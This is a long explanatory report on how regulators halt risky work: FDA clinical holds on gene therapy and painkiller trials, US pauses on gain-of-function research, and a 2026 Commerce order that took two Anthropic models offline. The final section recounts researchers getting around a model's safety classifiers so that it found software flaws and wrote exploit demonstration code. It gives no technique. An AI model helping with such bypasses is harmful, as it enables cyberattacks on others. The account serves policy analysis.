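The FDA must try to resolve a problem with the trial's sponsor before imposing a clinical hold, unless patients face an immediate and serious risk. It can impose the hold by telephone but must explain it in writing within 30 days. FDA guidance from 2000 distinguishes complete holds from partial holds, which stop only some of the work, such as testing a higher dose.

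To restart, the sponsor must answer every issue the FDA raised. The agency then has 30 days to lift the hold or give its reasons for keeping it. Congress wrote this deadline into law in the 1990s, and the FDA changed its rules to match. If the FDA misses the deadline, the trial still can't resume. The 30 days begin only when the reply is complete, so the deadline doesn't shorten the wait for a sponsor that needs two years to collect missing data. A sponsor that disagrees with the hold can ask the agency to reconsider.

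### Jesse Gelsinger's death

Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old from Arizona, had a liver disorder that impaired his ability to process ammonia. In September 1999 researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Institute for Human Gene Therapy gave him a modified cold virus carrying a corrective gene. They were testing whether the treatment was safe and did not expect him to benefit. He died four days later, and the institute stopped the trial.

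The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Clinical Trials Put on Hold at Gene-Therapy Lab* reported that the FDA placed that trial and the institute's seven other applications on hold in January 2000, after a two-month inspection. Inspectors found that researchers had not stopped the trial or promptly told the FDA when two earlier patients had severe toxic reactions. Gelsinger's ammonia level on the day before his infusion had been too high for him to qualify. The institute had also taken nearly a year to report the deaths of two monkeys in a similar study.

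The institute replied that these lapses had not caused the death, and that the monkeys had received about 17 times the highest human dose. It added that the FDA had received full reports on the two earlier patients more than six months before letting the trial continue in August 1999, which would mean the regulator had missed the same warning.

The FDA's doubts were about supervision at this institute, so it stopped only the trials there. But poor reporting turned out to be common. A Senate hearing in February 2000 revealed that researchers had filed only 39 of 691 reports of serious adverse events on time with the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American medical research.

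To address this shared fault, the agencies required gene therapy researchers to submit their safety monitoring plans to the FDA before starting trials, according to California Healthline's *GENE THERAPY*. The FDA and NIH also began holding quarterly meetings where research teams could compare safety results. The institute gave up trials in people that May.

The meetings addressed a gap in safety monitoring. In its *Gene Therapy Patient Tracking System*, the FDA acknowledged that its safety systems were largely organised around individual products. It wanted to look for trends across related products and catch harm that might appear years after treatment.

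### A cure that caused leukaemia

Boys with the inherited disease X-SCID lack working T cells, a type of white blood cell, and without treatment usually die of infections in their first year. A bone marrow transplant can save them, but many have no well-matched donor. At the Necker Hospital in Paris, Alain Fischer's team removed blood-forming stem cells from the marrow of 11 boys, added a working copy of the faulty gene, and returned the cells. Nine of them recovered well enough to leave hospital and live fairly normal lives.

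The team delivered the gene with a retroviral vector, a virus altered so that it cannot multiply. The vector inserts the gene permanently into a cell's DNA, at a largely random place. In 2002, almost three years after his treatment, one boy developed leukaemia. The vector had inserted itself inside LMO-2, a gene involved in the growth of early blood cells that normally switches off as T cells mature. Control sequences in the vector had apparently switched it back on. In a second boy, the vector had inserted itself just beside the same gene.

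Christof von Kalle, who analysed the boys' cells, estimated that about one insertion in 100,000 would fall close enough to LMO-2 to activate it. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee Minutes of Meeting* (2003) gives doses of 2 million to 150 million cells. At that rate, a dose of 100 million would contain about 1,000 cells with such an insertion. Most of the boys probably received some of these cells but stayed well, so leukaemia must also have required other changes. One suspected contributor was the corrective gene itself, which helps T cells multiply.

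### Three trials, then thirty

In September 2002, after the first case, the FDA stopped the three US trials that most resembled the French one. It did not announce this until October, according to California Healthline's *FDA Halts Three Gene Therapy Trials After Patient Develops Cancer*. Some experts warned against overreacting, since two of the boy's relatives had also developed cancer at an early age.

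The FDA's outside advisers met on 10 October and recommended letting the trials go ahead, although they could not determine whether gene therapy was riskier than the alternatives (BioCentury, *Abstinence may not be safer*, 2002). *FDA's Biological Response Advisory Committee* (Wilson and Simek, 2002) summarised their terms. Consent forms had to describe the leukaemia plainly, and doctors should test patients every three to six months for any one family of modified cells outgrowing the others. The advisers rejected a proposal to check where the vector had inserted itself into the genome before returning the cells to patients, because no laboratory could do it.

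None of the three trials had restarted when the FDA learned of the second case on 20 December, according to Science (2003). Two cases were very unlikely to be a coincidence. American children develop acute lymphoblastic leukaemia at a rate of about 3.7 per 100,000 a year. At that rate, the chance of a single case among 11 boys followed for three years is about 1 in 800 (33 × 0.000037 ≈ 0.0012), and the chance of two is less than one in a million.

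The FDA stopped 27 more trials on 14 January 2003, 25 days after it heard the news. Philip Noguchi, who ran the agency's gene therapy office, said officials had wanted to evaluate the risks and benefits thoroughly because they knew what such an action would do to the field (Pollack, 2003, *Gene Therapy Trials Halted*). The three trials most like the French one were already on hold, which made waiting easier to defend. But doctors cannot remove a vector from a patient's stem cells, so anyone treated during those 25 days would carry the risk for years.

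### Which trials belonged together

The January hold covered every active trial that used retroviral vectors to put genes into blood-forming stem cells, whatever disease the patients had. Counting the three stopped earlier, the holds affected about 15% of the 200 gene therapy trials under way in the country and half of the 60 that used retroviruses. The other half modified other kinds of cell. The FDA considered stem cells more dangerous to modify because they live long and multiply, giving an altered cell more opportunity to become cancerous.

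The FDA knew of no American patient with a similar illness. Noguchi said there was "no evidence that the subjects in these 27 trials are actually at risk". Donald Kohn, a Los Angeles paediatrician running two of the affected trials, counted more than 100 earlier US patients who had received such treatment without developing anything like cancer. At the French rate of 2 in 11, about 18 of every 100 patients would have developed leukaemia.

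That safety record was less reassuring than it looks, because most of the earlier trials had had little or no success. The FDA's advisers had remarked in October that gene therapy is safe if no gene gets into the cells. The French doctors found the danger because their treatment worked, which meant that the gene had entered their patients' cells.

On the day of the FDA's announcement, NIH urged a broader halt than the FDA had ordered. It asked researchers to stop using retroviruses to modify any blood-forming cells or blood cells, including mature ones, because nobody had yet established which type of cell had become cancerous. Only the FDA could order a trial to stop, as BioWorld (2003) pointed out, but NIH could withhold its own funding, as it later did for some risky pathogen research.

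Hospital ethics boards often treated NIH's advice as binding. The National Cancer Institute's board postponed a trial using mature immune cells, although the FDA had not stopped it. Carl June, of the University of Pennsylvania, suspended an HIV trial even though patients with modified mature T cells had gone hundreds of patient-years without a case of leukaemia. The American Society of Gene Therapy asked the two agencies to coordinate their recommendations.

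Germany's regulator had acted sooner and more broadly, recommending in September 2002 that all trials with retrovirally modified cells stop. It did so after the first French case and a mouse study in which the same technique had led to leukaemia. The Paul-Ehrlich-Institut (2003) announced in February that some trials could start or resume. A London X-SCID trial continued after the first French case and paused only in January 2003. It was enrolling again by June, according to NIH's June *Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee Minutes of Meeting* (2003).

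### Lifting the holds one by one

NIH's advisers voted 10–0 on 10 February to limit retroviral treatment for X-SCID to patients whose transplants had failed or who had no suitable donor. They found too little evidence to justify stopping other retroviral trials, including those for other immune deficiencies, which suggested that the FDA had stopped too many.

The FDA's advisers met on 28 February and were more cautious. They voted 19–1 to let stem-cell trials proceed if patients had no acceptable alternative, according to Tufts Journal's *Gene therapy*, but unanimously favoured holding the X-SCID trials for another 18 months to two years. California Healthline's *FDA Panel Recommends 'Severely Restricted' Participation in Gene Therapy Trials* reported that patients who had exhausted other options could take part in those trials. Daniel Salomon, the panel's chair, said it would take about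 two more years to know how safe the treatment was, because the leukaemia appeared so late.

The advisers recommended judging each of the 27 other trials on its own risks and benefits, according to Pink Sheet's *Stem Cell Retroviral Gene Therapy Trials May Proceed On Case-By-Case Basis*. Researchers had to inform patients of the two French cases and watch for signs of leukaemia. By June, 13 of the 27 research teams had sent acceptable answers, as reported in *Review of Selected ASGT Annual Meeting Sessions related to Retroviral Vectors*, slides from an NIH meeting.

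These conditions let patients make a better-informed choice and gave doctors a chance to treat leukaemia early, but they did not make the vector safer. The FAA would hardly have let airlines fly the 737 MAX again just because passengers had been warned of the risk. The FDA could accept such terms because the patients were often very ill and could themselves benefit from the treatment. Some researchers still wanted more caution. Harry Malech of NIH, for example, said he would wait a year or two before starting his X-SCID trial, whatever the committees decided.

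In early 2005, after a third leukaemia case in France, the FDA again stopped three US trials for severe immune deficiencies. It made no formal announcement, and the researchers had to repeat most of the approval process, according to California Healthline's *FDA Suspends Gene Therapy Experiments After Cancers Reported*. The FDA's advisers recommended that two of the three trials resume only for patients who had not responded to alternatives such as a transplant, according to California Healthline's *FDA Advisory Committee Recommends Resumption of One of Three Suspended Gene*.

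### Patients who could not wait

Halting a gene therapy trial can be more dangerous than the treatment when patients would otherwise die. While Fischer's team was treating boys with gene therapy, six other children received transplants from half-matched donors. Three died, two recovered fully, and one was still in hospital four months later with a severe complication. Both boys with leukaemia were alive at that point and had completed chemotherapy.

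Six patients are too few to settle the matter, and American doctors had better results. The FDA's advisers heard that up to 90% of children survived a half-matched transplant if they had it as newborns, compared with 50–75% if they had it later. For a baby diagnosed early, the hold therefore took away an alternative to a fairly good treatment. In April 2003, however, British experts declined to rank a half-matched transplant above gene therapy and recommended deciding case by case.

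Reserving gene therapy for children whose transplants had failed could delay the treatment and also make it look worse than it was. The FDA's advisers had noted in October that Fischer's success might depend on treating children who had not already had a transplant.

Steven Rosenberg of the National Cancer Institute told NIH's advisers that his melanoma patients typically lived less than a year, whereas the French leukaemias had taken almost three years to appear. Richard Junghans, a cancer researcher at Harvard, argued that dying adults who knew the facts should be free to choose. Dale Hammerschmidt, a specialist in research ethics, replied that a patient's consent cannot justify an unreasonable risk. But a cancer that takes three years to appear is hardly an unreasonable risk for someone with a year to live. In any case, the FDA's hold did not cover Rosenberg's and Junghans's work, which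 used mature cells.

The FDA had also anticipated the objection. In its announcement, reproduced in Third World Network's *US Suspends Gene Therapy Trials* (2003), it offered to consider requests to treat patients with fatal or life-threatening diseases and no viable alternative. Most of the suspended trials were testing treatments not known to be effective, and Junghans himself pointed out that the earliest trials cannot promise participants a benefit. The suspension probably harmed mainly a small number of children with immune deficiencies, and the exception could help them only if the FDA answered requests quickly.

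### The final tally

Of the 20 boys who received this kind of gene therapy for X-SCID in Paris and London, five had developed leukaemia by the end of 2007, four in Paris and one in London. One of them died, as MDedge also reported. Doctors diagnosed the London boy about two years after his treatment, so he had joined the trial after it resumed. He survived, as did most of the boys treated in London while other countries waited.

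Later trials suggest that the FDA was right to disregard the patients' disease when it decided which trials to put on hold. In 2004 doctors in Frankfurt used a retroviral vector to treat two men with chronic granulomatous disease, another immune disorder. The vector activated a different growth gene, and both men developed a serious bone marrow disorder that can turn into leukaemia. In a German trial for a third immune disease, Wiskott-Aldrich syndrome, seven of ten boys developed leukaemia. The risk was much lower in ADA-SCID, where doctors had treated dozens of children before they reported the first leukaemia in 2020.

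The FDA's decision to leave mature cells out of its hold has also held up better than NIH's broader advice. Doctors have since treated tens of thousands of cancer patients with CAR-T, which adds a gene to the patient's own T cells, which are mature cells. By the end of 2023 the FDA knew of 22 T-cell cancers after more than 27,000 doses in the United States. In January 2024 it required a warning on every product in the class but left them all on sale.

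### Painkillers that block nerve growth factor

In 2010 the FDA placed a hold on a whole class of experimental painkillers without knowing how they caused harm. The drugs were antibodies that block nerve growth factor, a protein involved in pain. In June the FDA stopped Pfizer's osteoarthritis trials of one such drug, tanezumab, because some patients' joints had deteriorated so fast that they needed replacing. That December, after a case of bone death in another company's trial, it concluded that the problem might affect the whole class and stopped Regeneron's drug too. Trials for cancer pain could continue.

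The FDA's holds on the two classes rested on different kinds of evidence. In 2003 investigators could see the vector beside the growth gene in the leukaemia cells. In 2010 the FDA knew only that patients taking drugs with the same target had similar injuries. Arthritis itself destroys joints, so it was harder to tell which injuries the drugs had caused. But people with arthritis had other painkillers, so waiting was less harmful.

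The FDA's advisers voted 21–0 in March 2012 to let development continue with precautions, including limits on combining the antibodies with common anti-inflammatory drugs. Nerve changes in animals then led to a second round of holds, which lasted until 2015 for Pfizer. The two long holds delayed the trials that eventually confirmed the joint damage. In 2021 another panel voted 19–1 that Pfizer's plan would not ensure that tanezumab's benefits outweighed its risks, and the company abandoned the drug.

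### Holds on one company

The best-known gene therapy holds since 2021 have each covered a single sponsor. In February 2021, bluebird bio suspended two sickle cell trials after one patient developed leukaemia and doctors diagnosed a related bone marrow disorder in another. The FDA imposed a hold the following week. The company also stopped selling a treatment for another blood disease in Europe because it used the same vector, although no patient given it had fallen ill.

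The vector came from a lentivirus, a type of retrovirus, and researchers had redesigned it to avoid switching on nearby genes. The vector was present in the first patient's leukaemia cells, but an investigation found that it was very unlikely to have caused the disease. The FDA lifted the hold in June. Other companies had continued to use lentiviral vectors, and a class-wide hold would have stopped much of the work on CAR-T because of a false alarm.

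Two months later the FDA stopped bluebird's trial for cerebral adrenoleukodystrophy, a fatal brain disease in boys, after a patient developed the same type of bone marrow disorder. This time the vector probably caused the disorder. By 2024 doctors had reported blood cancers in seven of 67 treated boys. Both this therapy and bluebird's sickle cell treatment used lentiviral vectors, but this one had a stronger control sequence, so their risks could be quite different.

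A clinical hold stops trials but not sales of an approved product. Three patients had died of liver failure after receiving Sarepta Therapeutics' gene therapies for muscle diseases. In July 2025, the FDA put the company's trials for limb-girdle muscular dystrophy on hold, but two of the patients who died had received Elevidys, an approved product for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The agency therefore had to ask Sarepta to suspend Elevidys shipments voluntarily. Sarepta at first refused to stop shipments for patients who could still walk, then agreed three days later. The FDA let shipments to those patients resume within a week.

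In January 2026 the FDA stopped trials of two Regenxbio gene therapies after doctors found a brain tumour in a child who had received one of them about four years earlier. Early tests suggested that the therapy's viral vector had inserted itself into the tumour cells' DNA and activated a growth gene. The FDA included the second therapy because it was a similar product for a similar disease. It did not stop every product based on the same type of virus, which Novartis uses in Zolgensma, an approved treatment for spinal muscular atrophy.

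## The US pauses on funding for risky pathogen research

In October 2014 the White House paused funding for some research on influenza and on the coronavirus diseases SARS and MERS, because officials worried that a virus could escape from a laboratory and start a pandemic. There were no known illnesses from the research at the time, whereas the FDA stopped gene therapy trials after children had developed leukaemia.

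Scientists call this work gain-of-function research. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* describes it as the study of infectious agents or toxins that scientists have altered to be better at causing disease, spreading or infecting new hosts. Researchers do it to predict how viruses will evolve and to prepare vaccines and treatments. Much ordinary microbiology also gives an organism some new ability, so a rule against the dangerous kind has to pick out a few experiments from many harmless ones.

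The dispute became public in 2011, when scientists announced that they had made a bird flu virus that could pass between mammals. The first pause was voluntary. The researchers announced a 60-day halt to their work on the virus but, according to Yandell in *Regulating Dangerous Research*, continued it until January 2013. Laboratories in several countries took part regardless of who funded them, which no American funding rule could have achieved. But the researchers could end the halt whenever they chose.

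### Accidents in federal laboratories

In June 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) disclosed that dozens of its staff might have come into contact with live anthrax bacteria that colleagues thought they had killed. In July workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on NIH's campus. That month the CDC also admitted it had sent another federal laboratory a sample contaminated with dangerous bird flu, though nobody fell ill in any of the three incidents.

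None of these lapses happened during gain-of-function research, but they showed that trained people in well-equipped laboratories make mistakes. That was a reason to think any pathogen was more likely to escape than previously thought. The White House then paused the research in which an escape might do the most damage. That was defensible because influenza spreads easily from person to person and anthrax hardly ever does.

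Two estimates of the likelihood of such a disaster differed by a factor of 100,000 or more, and nobody had a long enough record of past accidents to tell which was closer to the truth. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who wanted tighter controls, and Tom Inglesby, a biosecurity expert, estimated in 2014 that one laboratory working for a year on a virulent, transmissible flu virus had a chance of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 of starting a pandemic. For ten such laboratories working for ten years, the chance would be between 1% and 10%. Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the bird flu teams, answered with assumptions that put such accidents billions of years apart.

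### Twenty-one projects

The pause applied to new federal funding for projects that officials could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air among mammals. Officials also asked researchers with existing grants or private money to stop voluntarily. An agency's head could exempt work that was urgently needed to protect public health or national security.

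Francis Collins, then NIH's director, later said that the pause had halted 21 projects and that NIH had exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. The MERS projects show why researchers disputed the pause's scope. MERS was killing about a third of known patients, and scientists needed laboratory animals for testing drugs and vaccines. Developing these animals could fall within the wording of the pause, even though the purpose was to treat a disease that people were already catching.

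After reviewing the halted projects one at a time, officials exempted ten, nearly half of them. The test was how urgently the public needed the work, so the exemptions don't prove that those projects were harmless.

### Three years to a review procedure

The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to recommend what should replace the pause. NIH hired a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the risks and benefits of the research, and the firm delivered more than 1,000 pages in December 2015. It mostly estimated how much riskier an altered virus would be than a natural one. It could not confidently estimate the absolute risk, which Lipsitch and Fouchier had been arguing about, because laboratories had kept too few records of accidents and errors.

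In May 2016 the board concluded that only a small part of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight. The White House issued guidance in January 2017, and NIH lifted the pause that December, when its parent department adopted a review framework. The framework required funding agencies to send a departmental panel any proposal likely to create, transfer or use an enhanced "potential pandemic pathogen". The panel considered, among other things, whether a safer method could answer the same question and whether the laboratory could do the work safely, but the agency made the final decision on funding.

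Researchers whose projects had stopped could do nothing to shorten the 38 months the government took to finish its own policy. By contrast, an airline can inspect its aircraft, and a drug company can send the FDA more data.

Many virologists thought the pause had delayed useful work for little gain. Lipsitch considered the new framework only a small step forward, and critics objected that the review panel met in secret. The panel reviewed only three projects in its first five years. *Strengthen oversight of risky research on pathogens* (Pannu, Palmer and colleagues, 2022) argued that the framework defined a potential pandemic pathogen too narrowly by requiring it to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) pointed out that Covid has a low fatality rate but devastated the world because it is so contagious. That year, the advisory board proposed extending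 reviews beyond pathogens with high fatality rates.

Covid also renewed scrutiny of NIH's 2016 decision that the pause did not cover bat coronavirus research it was funding in Wuhan through the American non-profit EcoHealth Alliance. Critics insisted that the pause had been meant to stop exactly this kind of work. NIH said in 2021 that the viruses in the project were too distantly related to the Covid virus to have caused the pandemic. But that did not settle whether the pause should have covered the research, and the dispute made many people distrust a system in which NIH decided which of its own grants were dangerous.

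A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. When the White House published it a year earlier, Lipsitch gave it an A minus, though he was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about the risky projects (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). Universities had already prepared to carry it out.

### The order of May 2025

On 5 May 2025, one day before the new policy would have begun, President Trump ordered officials to replace it. The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) also required agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the United States at least until the replacement was ready, and to end it in China and other countries without adequate oversight.

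The 2014 pause named three kinds of virus, but the 2025 order applied to any infectious agent or toxin. It listed seven outcomes, such as greater harmfulness, easier spread, a wider range of hosts or resistance to treatment. The order classed research as dangerous if it sought or achieved one of these outcomes and also "could result in significant societal consequences", which the order didn't define.

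NIH stopped accepting applications for such research two days later. On 18 June it announced that it would suspend existing projects immediately, and it gave grant holders until 30 June to identify any of their projects it had missed. The executive order had allowed for exceptions, but NIH refused to accept requests for them (*Implementation Update*, 2025). Elliott (2025) objected that universities had less than two weeks to review thousands of projects and that researchers who lost funding had no detailed appeals process. By contrast, a company under an FDA clinical hold gets written reasons and a deadline by which the FDA must reply.

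### How NIH chose the projects

NIH's leadership asked its infectious disease institute to identify projects that might meet the definition. The institute's staff drew up a list, then removed the projects they judged not to be really dangerous. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, then ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause. An NIH statement, reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, called the staff's assessment inappropriate.

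NIH suspended more than 40 awards, and in a letter to the White House, Memoli flagged another 172 for possible suspension. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for tuberculosis research, counted at least 22 tuberculosis projects among the suspended awards. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, so scientists don't usually expect it to cause a sudden pandemic, as Science reported. Other suspended projects studied the antibodies people make against deadly viruses and did not use pathogens directly.

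This is partly because the seven outcomes include resistance to treatment, a routine subject in tuberculosis research. But the order's second condition, about consequences for society, should have excluded most such work, and the institute's staff were removing projects from the list when Memoli overruled them. NIH could reply that an institute shouldn't decide which of its own grants are safe, and that a short pause does little harm while someone else checks, but this pause was not short.

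Nobody seems to have measured the harm from the suspensions. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year. If the suspended projects together had a 1 in 100 chance of leading to an advance that would prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to about 1,000 more deaths on average (1,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.01). The odds are invented, and the true figure may be far lower, but suspending these projects avoided hardly any pandemic risk.

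Scientific societies protested that the suspended research was already under close scrutiny. The White House then missed the order's 120-day deadline for the new policy, and some opponents of gain-of-function research feared that meaningful restrictions would never come. One of them, Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

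### The policy of July 2026

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came more than ten months late. It turned the pause into a permanent ban on federal funding for research that meets the definition. The ban covers attempts to create "mirror life", microbes built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in natural organisms. Such microbes could in theory threaten all life on Earth. Some scientists thought it was too early for a ban.

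Work that might meet the definition can go ahead only after review by a single independent board, which addresses the old complaint that funders were judging their own grants. The board should normally advise the funding agency within 90 days, but agencies can ask for a decision within 30 days in an emergency or for national security. The board may also audit up to a quarter of the cases in which researchers declared that their work was not dangerous.

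Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the suspension ends when agencies have issued guidance and the board exists, and each flagged project then goes through the new procedure. Some projects will presumably fail it and never restart. The policy sets the deadline for the guidance at 120 days in one passage and 180 in another, which means either mid-November 2026 or mid-January 2027. In mid-November, about 17 months into the suspensions, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a page of regulatory news for its researchers, still listed NIH's guidance as awaited and the flagged projects as paused.

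### Defining dangerous research

Lipsitch, who had cautiously welcomed the 2025 order, thought the 2026 policy could be either too permissive or too restrictive, depending on how officials applied it. Its central term, "significant negative societal consequences", leaves room for both. The term means an event with substantially negative effects on an area such as public health, farming or the economy. One example is a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, which a bad winter flu season can also cause.

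Under the policy, research "has the potential" for such an outcome if experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood". The policy gives no number, so one expert might draw the line at 1 in 20 and another at 1 in 10,000. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, made the more basic objection in Science that researchers often do an experiment because they cannot predict what it will produce.

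A list of named pathogens would be easier to follow than a broad definition, because a scientist could check it in a minute. But a list leaves out whatever its writers failed to foresee, and even the 2017 framework's narrower definition would have missed a virus like the one that causes Covid. A broad definition avoids that problem only if someone with good judgment applies it quickly, and in 2025 NIH told the people applying its broad definition not to use their judgment.

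The penalties also encourage caution. A scientist who fails to recognise and report unexpected dangerous results can lose current funding and be ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology, the main critic in CIDRAP's coverage, wanted the government to spend on safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work. A researcher choosing between two projects has a reason to avoid the one that might need review, and work avoided for this reason won't appear on a list of suspended grants.

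### Beyond the funder's reach

No general federal law with enforceable penalties governs laboratory safety, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). One programme regulates who may hold certain dangerous agents and toxins, but otherwise federal policy mostly does not restrict privately funded research. In 2022 Boston University scientists drew criticism for experiments on a modified coronavirus. The university said it had not needed NIH's clearance because it had paid for the experiments itself, although NIH grants had helped develop the tools.

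The government can use its funding to influence research it doesn't pay for. Under the 2026 policy, a university that receives federal life-science funding must check all its life-science research and report dangerous work funded by others. If it breaks the rules, it may lose its grants, which is strong pressure on a university with hundreds of NIH awards. A company that takes no federal money is only encouraged to follow similar procedures and warned that refusing may count against it if it later applies for federal funding.

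The 2025 order called for a strategy on privately funded research within 180 days, including a proposal for any legislation the strategy required. The policy published in July 2026 still left the matter for a working group to explore. According to the policy, stopping all such research would require further legislation.

Work abroad is harder still to control. The United States can stop paying a foreign laboratory, but the laboratory can continue with its own government's money and no longer has to report to NIH. By ending a grant, the United States keeps its money out of the research but loses one of its few means of supervising it, and a virus that escaped from the laboratory could still reach the United States.

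The policy also exempts purely computational research unless it involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns. Researchers may use software to design a new biological agent, but the rules cover a federally funded plan to make one. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that the White House would instead convene a group of agencies to monitor the use of AI in biology.

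## The June 2026 US order against two Anthropic models and the halt powers proposed since

In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all users worldwide. The order bound only Anthropic, which makes it closer to the FDA's holds on a single company's trials than to an industry-wide halt. It tested whether the government had the power to stop a frontier model. It stopped the release of the two finished models but left Anthropic free to train new ones.

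### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released both products on Tuesday 9 June. They were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable, for general use, had stronger safeguards, including smaller AI systems called classifiers that block requests resembling preparation for a cyberattack. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted organisations to use in defending computer systems.

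Within three days, researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got Fable to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and a 24-hour scramble followed, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

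A letter from the Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to have a licence to provide either model to any foreign person, whether abroad or in the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone within hours. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the danger, and officials had offered only verbal evidence.

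On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The Commerce Department lifted its controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless coding work more often. The company promised the government early access to future models and quicker warnings about serious bypasses, which partly continued its existing practice.

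Anthropic and the government settled the matter privately, without publishing a standard for what had triggered the order or what satisfied the government, as Maldonado complained in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*. Other developers could therefore learn little about how to avoid or end a similar order. The FAA's 1979 suspension of the DC-10, by contrast, included a condition for lifting it.

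### How dangerous was the bypass?

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's account, as given by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that a "highly credible trusted partner" had demonstrated the bypass, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. He said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and accused the company of having "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety".

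Anthropic said the technique had uncovered only a few minor, already known flaws. When it gave the same task to less capable models, many, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. Every model it tested could also write the demonstration code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. Anthropic argued that recalling models over a bypass this narrow would essentially stop all developers from releasing new ones.

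The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. Politico reported that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to pull Fable voluntarily, which supports part of Sacks's version. Anthropic did not say in its two public posts whether officials had asked it to do so. The two sides mainly disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was. The published evidence on that question favours Anthropic, which named the models it had tested and said what they could do.

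But most of that evidence comes from Anthropic, including its report that government testers considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Anthropic also produced a fix in less than three weeks, so asking for one was reasonable.

On 12 June officials knew much less. They had a report from a credible company about a model only three days old. Anthropic described the version with fewer safeguards as better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Stopping the model briefly to investigate would have been a defensible precaution, like Europe's suspension of the 737 MAX.

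The choice of target is harder to defend. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with comparable abilities. If Anthropic was right about those models, they shared the fault, and an attacker could have used one of them instead. If Anthropic was wrong, the government had a good reason to single out Fable but never published it. Maldonado proposes that before restricting an American model, officials should have to show that the same capability isn't already available elsewhere.

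The government also had less restrictive options. Maldonado suggests it could have told Anthropic about the bypass in confidence and set a deadline for fixing it, as security researchers do with flaws in ordinary software. Officials themselves used a narrower measure on 26 June, when they let vetted American organisations use Mythos again.

### The earlier dispute with the Pentagon

The government and Anthropic were already in dispute. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as further proof that he had been right to expel Anthropic from the Pentagon.

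In August, federal judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally against Anthropic. She found that officials had wanted to "make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government and had no articulable basis for thinking it would sabotage its model (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). In a separate case, a divided appeals court panel let the Pentagon exclude Claude models from its supply chain. Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

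Neither case concerned the June order, which came from a different department. The Commerce Department also lifted its controls within three weeks, when it could have kept them in place if it mainly wanted to punish Anthropic. But it had not explained the danger publicly, so outsiders had little besides the quarrel by which to judge the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* pointed out that the department could have ended the speculation by publicly describing the threat and the steps that would remove it.

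### Users abroad

Anthropic said it had deployed the recalled model to hundreds of millions of people. Many allied governments were relying on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical computer systems, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The order therefore took a defensive tool away from those governments because of a bypass in Fable.

A week earlier, the administration had directed American national security agencies to make sure no company could disable an AI system their staff depended on. Allied agencies now worried that the US government could disable the systems they depended on. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, said a nation dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight".

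Maldonado expects some foreign customers to turn to Chinese models with downloadable weights, which no American authority can recall. That is plausible but hard to measure, because a customer might choose a Chinese model for its price. If it happens, the US government will have less control over the models people use than it had before the order.

### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department controls exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations. It can send a company an "is informed" letter to impose a new licence requirement on a particular kind of transaction. The letter takes effect immediately, without public notice or comment. The department had regularly used such letters to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

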